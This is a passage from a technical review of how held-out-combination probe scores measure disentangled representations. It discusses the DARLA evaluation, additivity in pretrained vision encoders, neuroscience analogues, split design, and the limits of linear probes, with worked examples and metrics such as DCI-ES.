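4. Changing the room leaves the object probe's output alone, so the room's shift is perpendicular to the object probe's weights. Those weights point along the object's shift, which makes the two shifts perpendicular.

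Conversely, in this setting, if a representation is additive with perpendicular directions, the probe classifies every combination correctly. Any permitted training set contains a pair of combinations that differ only in the object, and no two points from opposite classes can be closer together than such a pair. The probe therefore finds the same direction whichever permitted set it is trained on.

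The theorem's conclusion is strong because it assumes stability, which requires exactly equal probabilities. No finite experiment will produce these, and Uselis and colleagues call the assumption an idealisation. Their proof also covers only factors with two values, while DARLA's object factor has four. A more practical lesson for DARLA is to look at more than one split. A probe can score highly on a single split despite a sizeable interaction between factors, but nearly identical probes on every split are much harder to explain without an approximately additive representation.

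### How additive are real encoders?

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close pretrained vision models come to this ideal. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The images included two-dimensional shapes, rendered animals and a robot arm.

To test for additivity, they first kept only the part of the representation that the probes use and rescaled it so that a few large directions would not dominate. They then subtracted the overall mean and estimated a vector for each factor value by averaging all the representations that share it. They predicted the representation of each combination by adding up its vectors and calculated $R^2$, the share of variance that these sums explain.

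The pretrained models reached an $R^2$ of 0.4 to 0.6. A network with random weights reached 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every pretrained model scored higher than it on every dataset. So the pretrained models' representations are partly additive, but an additive fit leaves around half of the rescaled variance unexplained. Directions for different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. Directions for the same factor had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, well short of 1.

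Models with a higher $R^2$ also had higher accuracy on unseen combinations, and the random network came last on both. This is the most direct evidence that held-out combination accuracy tracks additivity in large encoders. The two measurements may not be independent, since the probes that produce the accuracy also determine which part of the representation enters $R^2$. However, Uselis and colleagues found the same trend when they replaced the trained probes with CLIP-style text prompts such as "a photo of a cat", whose representations can serve directly as a classifier's weights. The relation also held across very different amounts of training data. But it is a correlation across models that differ in size, data and training method, any of which could raise both numbers.

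### The same test in neuroscience

Cross-condition generalisation performance, a measure from neuroscience, is nearly the same test applied to brain recordings. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) average it over all ways of choosing the experimental conditions on which the classifier trains, so their measure depends less on the choice of split than DARLA's does. They also compare it with the scores of artificial data in which the conditions lie at random positions, because ordinary decoding often works on such data even when their geometry isn't useful.

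In the experiment by Bernardi and colleagues, monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The task had two sets of rules, called contexts, which switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Three of the divisions correspond to context, reward and the correct action. For each division, they trained a linear probe on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two.

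A classifier trained on all conditions could read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex just after an image appeared, with an accuracy of about 0.9. When some conditions were held out of training, its accuracy on them was at chance. In another prefrontal area, shortly before the image appeared, accuracy on held-out conditions was about 0.8. The context was readable in both cases, but only the neurons in the second case represented it in a way that carried over to other conditions.

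Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. From the last hidden layer, a linear classifier could then almost perfectly recover all 35 divisions of the digits into two groups of four, but it generalised to held-out digits only for the two divisions the network had learned to report.

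Bernardi and colleagues also introduced the parallelism score, which needs no classifier. For a variable such as context, they pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other and take the direction from the first mean to the second. The score is the average cosine between these directions, under the pairing that maximises it. With four conditions and a fixed pairing, this is the alignment defined above. They caution that a high parallelism score does not guarantee generalisation. If the four means form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle, the directions are parallel but the two factors are not perpendicular, and the classifier's threshold can end up in the wrong place, as in the example with 58% accuracy. The test conditions may also lie much closer together than the training conditions, which leaves less room for noise.

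The recordings confirm that good generalisation doesn't require a perfectly additive code. Nearly all 35 divisions were decodable, including ones that depend on interactions between the three variables. Bernardi and colleagues simulated perfectly additive codes with the same generalisation performance, and far fewer divisions were decodable from them. The worked example with $|a|=2$ and $|d|=1$ also combines good generalisation with a decodable interaction. The object probe is 91% accurate in the new room, and a probe along $d$ classifies whether $s$ and $c$ have the same sign with 84% accuracy, which would be impossible in an additive code.

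Most of the neurons responded to several variables at once, so the code was far from axis-aligned. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found the same in people. They recorded hippocampal neurons while participants chased prey in a video game, and the neurons responded to mixtures of gaze direction and the positions of the player, the prey and a predator.

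Generalisation performance may also be related to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, generalisation performance for context fell by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in both prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, nearly as much as generalisation performance in the prefrontal areas. Bernardi and colleagues found no significant fall in ordinary accuracy, but those estimates were about three times as noisy, so the contrast between the two measures is weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

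Yang and colleagues recently applied the test to public recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system: V4, an intermediate stage, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one. They chose four categories (boats, tables, fruit and animals) that combine two factors, whether a thing is natural and whether it has limbs or legs. After they matched the number of recording sites, alignment was higher in IT by about 0.68 for both factors. A classifier trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other reached 60% for limbs and 66% for naturalness in IT, but 37% and 39% in V4.

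The V4 results are below chance, which suggests that the interaction there is stronger than either factor, so that the largest difference is between boats and animals on one side and tables and fruit on the other. The IT results are modestly above chance, and with only four categories they may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

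## How the choice of left-out combinations changes the score

A score on held-out combinations depends on both the representation and the split, so the same encoder can score 100% on one split and far less on another. In DARLA's example split, hats and balloons appear only in the pink room during training, and cans and cakes only in the green one, so the object predicts the room perfectly. A probe trained to predict the room could therefore use the object instead of the walls. It would be right on every training frame but wrong on every held-out frame, because the held-out pairs put each object in the other room.

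### When the object gives away the room

How much the probe relies on the object depends on the scale of the latents. In an illustrative example that is not from the DARLA paper, a perfectly disentangled code without noise has one latent that is +1 in the pink room and −1 in the green one. Four more latents record the object. The hat latent equals $s$ for a hat and 0 for anything else, and the other three work the same way. The value of $s$ sets how far apart the objects lie compared with the rooms, but it does not affect how well the code separates the two factors.

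We train the room probe on DARLA's four pairs and look for the maximum-margin classifier. By symmetry, it gives the room latent a weight $w$, the hat and balloon latents a weight $v$, the can and cake latents $-v$, and has no constant. Every training frame then lies on the correct side with an output of $w + sv$. The maximum-margin classifier reaches an output of 1 with the smallest possible weights, so we minimise $w^2 + 4v^2$ subject to $w + sv = 1$. The solution is

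$$w = \frac{4}{4+s^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s}{4+s^2}.$$

In a held-out pair the object's contribution has the wrong sign. Counting correct outputs as positive, the output is

$$w - sv = \frac{4-s^2}{4+s^2},$$

which is positive only when $s$ is below 2.

| Length $s$ | Weight on the room | Weight on each object | Training accuracy | Held-out room accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | ±0.20 | 100% | 100% |
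| 2 | 0.50 | ±0.25 | 100% | tie |
| 3 | 0.31 | ±0.23 | 100% | 0% |

The object probe gets every held-out pair right at any $s$. Each room contained two objects during training, so the probe has to use the object latents to tell a hat from a balloon. By a similar calculation, the held-out pairs have a margin of $s^2/(4+s^2)$, compared with 1 for the training pairs. The average of the two probes' accuracies is therefore 100% at $s=1$ and 50% at $s=3$, although the two codes are equally disentangled. One encoder may beat another on this split simply because its objects lie closer together relative to its rooms.

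The calculation applies to ordinary probes because training on the cross-entropy without a weight penalty leads towards the maximum-margin classifier. Once a probe classifies every training frame correctly, it can still lower the loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights keep growing. By then the loss on a frame is roughly $e^{-\text{output}}$, so the frames nearest the boundary account for almost all of the total loss. The loss falls fastest if the weights grow in the direction that keeps those frames as far from the boundary as possible. In this example the direction is the same from the first step, because all four training pairs are equally far from the boundary. Stopping early or adding a weight penalty would change the length of the weight vector but not the predictions.

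The score can also differ between splits of the same kind. Suppose a single latent encodes the object, with hats, cans, cakes and balloons in that order, spaced 1.5 apart. DARLA's split puts hats and balloons in one room during training and cans and cakes in the other. No threshold on the object latent separates these two groups, because hats and balloons are at opposite ends, so the room probe gets every held-out pair right. If hats and cans are instead in the pink room during training and cakes and balloons in the green one, a threshold between cans and cakes separates the groups, and the probe gets only half of the held-out pairs right.

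### A fifth training pair

One more training pair removes the problem, at least when there is no noise. We train on all four objects in the pink room and on the hat in the green room. The two hat pairs differ only in the room, so the probe can separate them only by the room latent, which needs a weight of at least 1 to produce outputs of +1 and −1. With a weight of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the probe classifies all five pairs correctly. The smallest weights that work therefore ignore the object, and the probe also classifies the three held-out pairs correctly at any $s$. So does the object probe. Training has to run long enough, because four of the five pairs are in the pink room and a probe stopped early is biased towards predicting pink.

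An additive code for two rooms and four objects has one vector per room and one per object, six in all. One of these is redundant, because adding any vector to both room vectors and subtracting it from all four object vectors doesn't change any combination. That leaves 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 free vectors, so four pairs cannot determine the code, while five can be enough.

We can see the same thing by drawing a dot for each room and each object and a line for each training pair. DARLA's four lines form two separate clusters, one containing the pink room, the hat and the balloon, and the other containing the green room, the can and the cake. On an additive code, a linear probe's output is a number for the room plus a number for the object. If we add 10 to the pink room's number and subtract 10 from the hat's and the balloon's, the training outputs stay the same, but the output for a hat in the green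 room falls by 10. The training outputs alone therefore don't determine the held-out outputs, which also depend on the size of the weights.

When the lines connect all the dots, the training outputs determine the rest. With the five pairs, for example, the output for a can in the green room must equal the output for the can in the pink room, minus that for the hat in the pink room, plus that for the hat in the green room. Connecting six dots takes at least five lines. The six splits that put two objects in each room have only four, so they all have the same defect as DARLA's example. Of the 56 ways to choose five pairs out of eight, 32 connect all the dots, and the other 24 leave out one object.

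### Which combinations are within reach

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a rule for any number of factors. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a single one per factor to mark its value. An unseen combination is reachable if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. The can in the green room is reachable from the five pairs because weighting three of them by +1, −1 and +1 produces it. For two factors, they prove that the reachable combinations are exactly the pairings within each connected cluster. On DARLA's split, these are the four training pairs, so no held-out pair is reachable.

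Their guarantee assumes that the logarithm of the data's density, given the factor values, is a sum of one term per factor plus a normalising constant. Additive representations satisfy this if the frames of each combination form equal, round Gaussian clouds. Any model of this form that matches the density of every training combination also matches the density of every reachable one. The guarantee does not cover unreachable combinations, because some models match the training combinations perfectly but are wrong on these. The proof uses the same trick as the drawing, adding an amount to one factor's term and subtracting it from the other's within a cluster.

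In large grids, a small share of the combinations is enough to make all the others reachable. With $m$ factors of $d$ values each, $2cd(m+1+\ln d)$ random draws make every combination reachable with a probability of at least $1-1/c$. For five factors with ten values each, about 1,660 draws from the 100,000 combinations give a probability of at least 90%. This bound gives no useful guarantee for small grids such as DARLA's, so we have to check their connections directly.

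An ordinary probe may misclassify a left-out combination even when it is possible to generalise to it from the training combinations. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round Gaussian clouds of standard deviation 1, centred at (±1, ±1), with the cloud at (−1, −1) missing from training. The only remaining cloud with a low second coordinate has a positive first coordinate, so a low second coordinate is evidence for a positive first one. The best possible classifier of the first coordinate's sign for the three training clouds has log-odds of $2x_1 + \ln(1+e^{-2x_2})$ in favour of a positive sign. At the centre of the missing cloud the log-odds are +0.13, so the classifier wrongly predicts a positive sign.

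The same thing limits the five-pair split. If noise blurs the difference between the rooms, the probe gains accuracy in training by treating cans, cakes and balloons as signs of the pink room. This is unavoidable with only two rooms, because any object in a held-out pair appears in training only in the other room. With ten rooms, an object held out of one room can still appear in the other nine, so seeing it rules out only one room.

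Mahajan and colleagues' own method predicts all factors jointly, corrects for how often each combination occurred in training, and calculates the missing constants for the unseen ones. They tested it by fine-tuning whole networks with one combination left out. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, ordinary training reached 68.0% on its worst combination when nothing was left out. With one combination left out, this fell to 7.5%, averaged over the choices of combination. Their method fell from 74.7% to 58.7%. The score also depended heavily on which combination was missing. An existing correction called supervised logit adjustment averaged 55.0%, but reached only 19.7% with the least favourable combination left out, so a result from a single split could be misleading.

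### Memorising pairs and taking shortcuts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study linear readouts trained by gradient descent on a fixed representation, the models closest to DARLA's probes. They assume that the similarity between two combinations depends only on how many factor values they share. On a training pair, the readout's output is the sum of one number for each of the two values and a third number specific to the pair. The third number allows the readout to fit any training labels, but an unseen pair has no such number, so its output is only the sum of the numbers for its two values. These readouts can therefore generalise only when such a sum expresses the answer. It can express room and object labels but not whether two items belong to the same group, so a readout that has learned A = B and B = C cannot generalise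 to A = C.

Even when the right answer is a sum of one term per factor, part of the learned output can depend on particular pairs of factor values. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, and these usually spread over everything the representation contains, including features specific to one pair. The part of the output that relies on those features is missing on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They measure how strongly the representation encodes a single factor by its salience $S$, which is 0.5 for an additive code and 0 if each combination has its own latent.

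If we train the probe in one room and test it in another, the held-out margin is $S/(1-S)$ times the training margin, or 0.67 times at $S=0.4$. When there are two objects and the room and object vectors have equal length, this ratio equals the alignment defined earlier.

The leak also depends on the split. In one of their tasks, the readout has to add up two hidden values, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one item belongs to a small reference set. If the reference set has $p$ items and its values average zero, as do those of all items, the outputs for new pairs shrink by the factor

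$$\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

At $S=0.4$ this is 0.67 for one reference item, 0.80 for two and 0.89 for four. The five-pair split has the same shape as the one-item case, where the shrinkage is greatest. A shrunken output keeps its sign, so in this task the leak would reduce a classifier's accuracy only through noise.

Shortcuts lower the score more because they can reverse the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this with a task in which a context cue decides which of two features determines the answer, 1 or 2. The hardest split leaves out all cases where the first feature indicates 2 and the second indicates 1. In the remaining data, the answer is 1 in two thirds of the cases with the first context and 2 in two thirds of the cases with the second. A readout can therefore predict the answer from the context and memorise the exceptions, but the context always suggests the wrong answer in the left-out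 cases. Their simple models scored either 100% or 0% on these cases, depending on how the representation weighted single factors against combinations. The room probe in the example above shows the same all-or-nothing pattern.

They found a similar effect in real encoders, using 1,800 disentanglement models trained on the pictures of hearts, ovals and squares. The shape was a cue for whether to report the horizontal or the vertical position. Most models scored below chance when a whole quadrant of positions was left out, but most scored above chance when only one pair of positions was left out. Accuracy was low on both splits, perhaps because these models barely represent shape, but the encoders and the task were the same for both.

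### Split designs in use

Researchers use several designs, and they differ in whether the held-out combinations are within reach.

| Design | What the probe trains on | Held-out combinations within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Each object in one room, as in DARLA's example | 4 of 8 pairs | No |
| One context to another | every object, in one room | No |
| One full context plus one linking pair | 5 of 8 pairs | Yes |
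| Random share of the grid | depends on the share | Only if the training pairs connect |
| One quadrant left out | 3 of 4 quadrants | Yes |
| One condition left out per side | 6 of 8 conditions | Yes |

Training in one context and testing in another is the simplest design, and it suits questions about a single factor. But it allows the shifted threshold described earlier, which the extra pair in the five-pair split helps prevent. That split is the four-object version of the anchor sets in the theorem by Uselis and colleagues.

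Random splits are common for large grids. Uselis and colleagues note that Schott and colleagues (2022) used random samples covering 70% of all combinations, while other designs require only that every factor value appear somewhere in training. That requirement does not guarantee that the held-out combinations can be inferred from the training ones. DARLA's example meets it, but none of the held-out pairs can be inferred from the training pairs.

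Leaving out a quadrant works for factors that vary continuously. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent networks to judge which side of each of several lines a point lies on, given only noisy measurements of the point. They then froze the networks, trained a linear decoder on three quadrants of the plane to recover the point's two coordinates, and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each quadrant. The median share of variance explained was 0.96 in the held-out quadrant and 0.97 when the decoder trained on all four. Both numbers come from the same networks, so the difference of 0.01 shows how little the decoder lost by missing a quadrant.

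Neuroscientists usually leave out one condition on each side of a division, as Bernardi and colleagues did in their study of monkeys. When eight conditions are divided into two groups of four, there are 16 ways to do this. If the eight conditions combine three two-valued factors, they correspond to the corners of a cube. No flat plane contains more than four corners, so the six remaining conditions always determine the positions of the two left out.

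*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied cross-condition generalisation to language models. The models had to respond "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf", under rules that reversed without notice. Context, response and outcome again make eight conditions, and Zeng and Wang scored all 35 divisions. Scoring every division guards against picking a favourable variable, just as averaging over splits guards against picking favourable conditions.

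### Combinations that are new to the encoder as well

In DARLA's test, the left-out pairs were new only to the probes. The left-out quadrants in the study by Vafidis and colleagues were also new only to the probes, because the networks had trained on points from the whole plane. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested pairs that were new to the encoder. They trained convolutional networks from scratch on pairs of handwritten digits and left some pairs out of all training. When these networks had to add values assigned to the digits, their outputs for new pairs shrank towards zero, as the theory for fixed representations predicts. The outputs shrank more when the training set had fewer pairs.

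Pretrained networks fall between these cases. Mahajan and colleagues removed a combination such as waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning data, but the networks they started from may have been pretrained on such photographs. For large models such as CLIP, we usually cannot tell which combinations are new.

When a combination is new to both the encoder and the probe, the score may be low because the encoder fails to represent the factor in unfamiliar inputs, or because it represents the factor in a way that the probe's rule does not fit. We can distinguish these cases by training a second probe on frames of all combinations, with the same frozen encoder. If this probe succeeds on new frames of the left-out combinations, the encoder does represent the factor in them, and the first probe failed because its rule did not generalize to those combinations.

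### What to report

Users should run several splits, check that each one connects all the factor values, and report the mean and worst result for each factor separately. In the example with $s=3$, averaging over both factors would give 50% and hide the difference between a room accuracy of 0% and an object accuracy of 100%. Users should also report when a dataset is too small for connected splits with enough held-out pairs, because the score then depends partly on the scale of the latents.

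Standardising the latents, so that each has the same spread across frames, removes arbitrary differences of scale between encoders. Latents that barely vary should be dropped first, since standardising would inflate their noise. Standardising does not correct for a bad split. In the example, it makes $s$ equal to 2.31 whatever it was before, so the room probe misclassifies every held-out pair on DARLA's split. Because each latent is rescaled separately, a rotated code may no longer score the same as the original, so anyone who wants to ignore rotation should report the unscaled result too.

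Every held-out score should appear with the probe's ordinary test accuracy, which is its accuracy on new frames of combinations in the training set. A low held-out score is evidence of a problem with the representation's geometry or the choice of split only if this ordinary accuracy is high.

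## What a linear probe cannot see

Higgins and colleagues note that their score measures disentangling only "up to linearity". A linear probe can therefore fail on a latent that carries one factor and nothing else, and succeed on an encoder that mixes the factors in every latent. The score can also be low because the encoder never recorded the factor. Factors without labels don't affect the score.

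### A separate code that the probe cannot read

Suppose one latent, $r$, carries only the room. It is 0 in the pink room, and +2 or −2 at random in the green one. The room probe gives a frame the probability $1/(1+e^{-(wr+b)})$ of showing the green room. With equal numbers of frames from both rooms, its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{b})+\tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1+e^{-2w-b})+\tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1+e^{2w-b}).$$

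Changing the sign of $w$ only swaps the last two terms, so the loss is symmetric around $w=0$. It is also convex, so its minimum lies at $w=0$. The best constant is then $b=0$, and the probe gives every frame a probability of one half. Unless another latent carries information about the room, its accuracy stays at chance on both training and held-out combinations.

A threshold between 0 and 2 would be right 75% of the time, but logistic regression does not choose it, because it minimizes cross-entropy, which also depends on how badly the frames at −2 are misclassified. In a finite sample, the frames at −2 and 2 never balance exactly, so the weight is slightly off zero and the boundary falls very close to 0. If the pink frames have any spread, the boundary cuts through the middle of them, and accuracy stays near 50%.

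A small neural network classifies the room perfectly. Two ReLU units compute max(0, *r*) and max(0, −*r*), which sum to |*r*|, and a threshold at 1 separates the rooms.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". The players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. The network therefore represents black pieces at opposite ends of the direction it uses, depending on whose turn it is. The representation was the same in both tests, and only the researchers' choice of factor changed.

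### A mixed code that scores perfectly

The two-object code from earlier can show the opposite error. In that code, *a* is +1 in the pink room and −1 in the green one, and *b* is +1 for a hat and −1 for a can. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives *c* = 0.71(*a* + *b*) and *d* = 0.71(*b* − *a*). Latent *c* is 1.41 for a hat in the pink room, −1.41 for a can in the green room, and 0 for the other two combinations. Its value identifies both factors half of the time and neither otherwise, so *c* carries 0.5 bits about each factor, as does *d*. MIG compares the two most informative latents for each factor, so it falls from 1 to 0.

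We train a room probe on every combination except the can in the green room. The maximum-margin probe computes 0.71*c* − 0.71*d*, which equals *a*. Its output for the missing combination is −1, which is correct. Rotation doesn't change the probe's predictions because the maximum-margin rule depends only on the distances between representations, and rotation preserves them.

This holds only if the training rule treats all directions alike. A penalty on the sum of squared weights does, but an L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, does not. Suppose the rotation is 60 degrees, so that *d* = −0.87*a* + 0.5*b*, and we choose the weights with the smallest L1 penalty that give outputs of at least 1 on the correct side. Recovering *a* exactly requires both latents and gives a penalty of 1.37, while using *d* alone gives 1.15. The L1 probe therefore has zero weight on *c*, and its boundary is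 at *d* = 0.5, halfway between the hat in the pink room (−0.37) and the hat in the green room (1.37). The can in the green room is at 0.37, on the pink side, so the probe misclassifies it. On the unrotated code, the same probe classifies it correctly.

Optimisers such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, also depend on the axes. The DARLA appendix doesn't report these settings, so we can't be sure that its scores are strictly unaffected by rotation.

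### A factor that the encoder dropped

A linear probe can score low because the encoder has lost a factor, and such a score is not evidence of entanglement. If an encoder loses the objects, as DARLA's β-VAE did with pixel error, but still records the room cleanly, the object probe can only use the room to predict the object. In DARLA's example split, each room contains two of the four objects during training, so the probe gets about 50% on familiar combinations. It gets 0% on held-out ones because it never predicts an object that was missing from that room in training. If the probe trains in a single room instead, the room doesn't help it predict the object, and it scores 25% in either room.

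Ordinary test accuracy distinguishes a missing factor from a failure to transfer. If the object is missing, the probe can only guess it from the room, even on familiar combinations. If each combination has its own latent, the probe is perfect on familiar combinations and fails only on new ones. Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish a missing factor from one that the encoder records nonlinearly, so that also requires a nonlinear probe. The table compares the cases without noise. Each probe in the table trains with the other factor fixed (the object probe in one room, the room probe on one object), so the other factor cannot help the probe predict its target.

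| Encoder | Linear probe, familiar combinations | Linear probe, held-out combinations | Nonlinear probe, familiar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room latent at 0 or ±2 | chance | chance | 100% |
| Object left out | chance (25%) | chance (25%) | chance (25%) |
| One latent per combination | 100% | near chance | 100% |
| Latents rotated by 45 degrees | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An encoder can also lose only part of the information about a factor. If it gives cans and cakes the same representation but keeps hats and balloons distinct, the object probe can score at most 75% on DARLA's split. Cans and cakes share a room during training in that split, so the room can't be used to tell them apart. A held-out score of 75% would then mean that everything the encoder recorded carried over to the new combinations. The held-out score should therefore be compared with the ordinary score, not with 100%.

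*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, retains spatial relations in its summary of a caption, such as which object is to the left of the other. In the last layer, replacing the linear probe with a neural network raised the paper's score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe on a list of the caption's words scored 0.359. The relation was therefore probably lost, not just encoded nonlinearly. However, the neural network did worse than the linear probe on the word lists, so a more flexible probe doesn't always perform better, and its failure alone cannot prove that the information is gone.

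### Factors without labels

The score covers only the room and the object, so an encoder can lose other factors, such as size, position or lighting, without lowering the score. For example, an encoder might store size and brightness only as their product, so that a small bright object looks the same as a large dim one. The score can still be 100%, even though nobody could recover the size from the encoding.

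This matters for an agent that needs to know where an object is to walk up to it. Higgins and colleagues also trained agents to control a robot arm, where the relevant properties include the positions of the arm, the object and the camera. They report the score only for the simulated rooms, where they had labels for room and object.

Probing in general has the same gap. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) compared image and speech models in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* and found that models with similar probing accuracy can differ substantially in disentanglement and in how their representations respond to changes in the input.

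### A stronger probe and its cost

A small neural network can read the latent at 0 or ±2, so it could replace the linear probe. But a powerful probe may separate the factors itself. It can do this even from raw pixels, just as an ordinary image classifier can recognise hats. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, although nonlinear probes led to the same conclusions there.

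*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used linear and neural network probes to predict properties of a series, such as its volatility, from a model's internal representations. Linear probes were about 30% to 42% accurate at the first layer (chance is 25%) and gained between 2.9 and 34.5 points after a feed-forward layer. Neural network probes had already reached their maximum accuracy at the first layer. They could recover the raw series and calculate the volatility themselves, so their accuracy didn't show where the model makes this information easy to use.

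*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The method matches the algorithm's variables to the network's internal activity. If the matching can be any nonlinear function, then under mild conditions every algorithm fits every network perfectly. In the experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and it carried over to unseen test data. Success on new examples therefore doesn't rule out that the matching function, rather than the network, is computing the algorithm.

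One safeguard is a control task, in which the same probe has to learn random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that these tasks were introduced because a probe can do well by memorising individual words. They would be of little use with DARLA's eight combinations, where even a linear probe can usually memorise any labels. Holding out combinations is a better check there, since a memorised answer does not help with a new pair, but it guards only against memorising. A large network used as a probe and trained on raw pixels from many rooms could learn to recognise hats and then find them in a new room, and that success would still be due to the probe rather than its input.

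### Accuracy as a function of probe capacity

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) train a series of probes with increasing capacity rather than a single probe. They extend the DCI scores with size, which compares the number of factors with the number of latents, and explicitness, which measures how easily a probe can extract each factor.

1. Train probes with capacities $\kappa_1 < \dots < \kappa_T$, starting with a linear one, and record each probe's loss on test data.
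2. Plot the loss against the capacity and draw a horizontal line at the lowest loss this encoder reaches.
3. Measure the area $A$ between the curve and the line, up to the capacity at which they meet.
4. Compute

$$E = 1-\frac{A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_b-\ell^*)},$$

where $\ell_b$ is the loss from guessing and $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss possible, usually 0.

If the linear probe does as well as any other, $A$ is 0 and $E$ is 1. If the loss falls in a straight line from the level of guessing to zero as capacity increases, $E$ is 0. For the latent at 0 or ±2, with five capacities numbered 0 to 4, the linear probe has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, and all the larger probes have a loss of 0. $A$ is then 0.35, the denominator is 1.39, and $E$ is 0.75. If only the largest probe did better than guessing, and its loss was 0, $E$ would be −0.75.

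An encoder that dropped the object also gets an explicitness of 1, because its linear probe and its best probe both do no better than guessing. We therefore have to read explicitness together with informativeness, which depends on the lowest loss at any probe capacity. The two can distinguish a missing factor from a nonlinear code, as the last column of the table above does.

Eastwood and colleagues tested these scores on about a million photographs of a robot arm, with seven labelled factors. They included an artificial code that mixes all the true factors evenly, much like the rotated code above. With neural network probes, this code scored 0.13 on disentanglement but 1.0 on both informativeness and explicitness. An ordinary VAE and a β-VAE had similar explicitness scores, 0.71 and 0.74, but their disentanglement scores were 0.15 and 0.46. So how easily a factor can be extracted is largely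 a different property from how well it is separated along the latents. Held-out combination accuracy is closer to a measure of how easily factors can be extracted.

Raw pixels had an informativeness of 0.99, the same as the VAE, so the best probe could not distinguish a trained encoder from no encoder. Explicitness did not completely solve this problem, because pixels scored 0.82, higher than the VAE. A linear probe on thousands of pixels has far more weights than one on ten latents, which gives longer representations an advantage. The order reversed with probes based on random Fourier features, where pixels scored 0.44 and the VAE scored 0.69.

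The effect of rotation also depends on the type of probe. With random forests, the explicitness of the evenly mixed code fell from 1.0 to 0.72, because a decision tree splits on one latent at a time. The original DCI scores came from predictors that favour particular axes, either random forests or the lasso, a linear predictor with an L1 penalty.

Across 30 encoders, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear probes on 14 further tasks. The choice of tasks partly explains this, since they were to predict weighted sums of the same seven factors or whether a factor was above its median. If a linear probe can extract the factors from an encoder, linear probes will almost inevitably do well on these tasks too.

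DCI-ES does not hold out combinations, so an encoder with one latent per combination could score perfectly on informativeness and explicitness. DCI-ES therefore cannot replace the DARLA test, but we could draw the same curve for held-out combinations. High scores also don't guarantee that one factor can be changed without affecting others. Mueller and colleagues found high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness in sparse autoencoder features, yet changing the top feature for one concept often affected several others.

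### When linearity is part of the goal

Whether a nonlinear code counts as a failure depends on the definition of disentanglement. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition on transformations instead of factors. In its example, an object moves up, down, left or right on a grid and changes colour around a circle of hues. If it leaves the grid on one side, it returns on the other. The transformations form a group $G$, which splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

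An encoder $f$ must satisfy $f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$ for every state $w$ of the world and every transformation $g$, so that a change in the world has a matching change in the representation. The representation is disentangled if it divides into subspaces that are each changed by only one kind of transformation. It is linearly disentangled if every such change can also be written as multiplication by a matrix.

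Linear disentanglement does not require the subspaces to line up with the latents, so the code rotated by 45 degrees counts as disentangled, and its perfect probe score is correct under this definition. The latent at 0 or ±2 is not linearly disentangled, because changing the room would have to map 0 to 2 and every matrix maps 0 to 0, so its low score is also correct.

But the definition doesn't exactly match what a linear probe can read. If the grid has four columns, a linearly disentangled code can place them around a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Moving right is then a rotation by 90 degrees, and a linear probe can identify every column. But a linear probe for whether the column is odd or even performs at chance, because opposite points on the circle belong to the same class and so both classes have the same mean. Conversely, the 2018 paper describes a trained VAE in which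 moving the object shifted a latent by a roughly constant amount. A linear probe can read such a latent, but a shift is not a matrix multiplication, so the code is not linearly disentangled.

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a score. In the simplest case, the pictures $x_n$ show one object after known rotations $g_n$. The score encodes each picture with the encoder $h$, undoes the rotation in the representation with a matrix $\rho(g_n^{-1})$, and measures how far the results scatter around their mean $M$:

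$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert \rho(g_n^{-1})\,h(x_n)-M\big\rVert^2.$$
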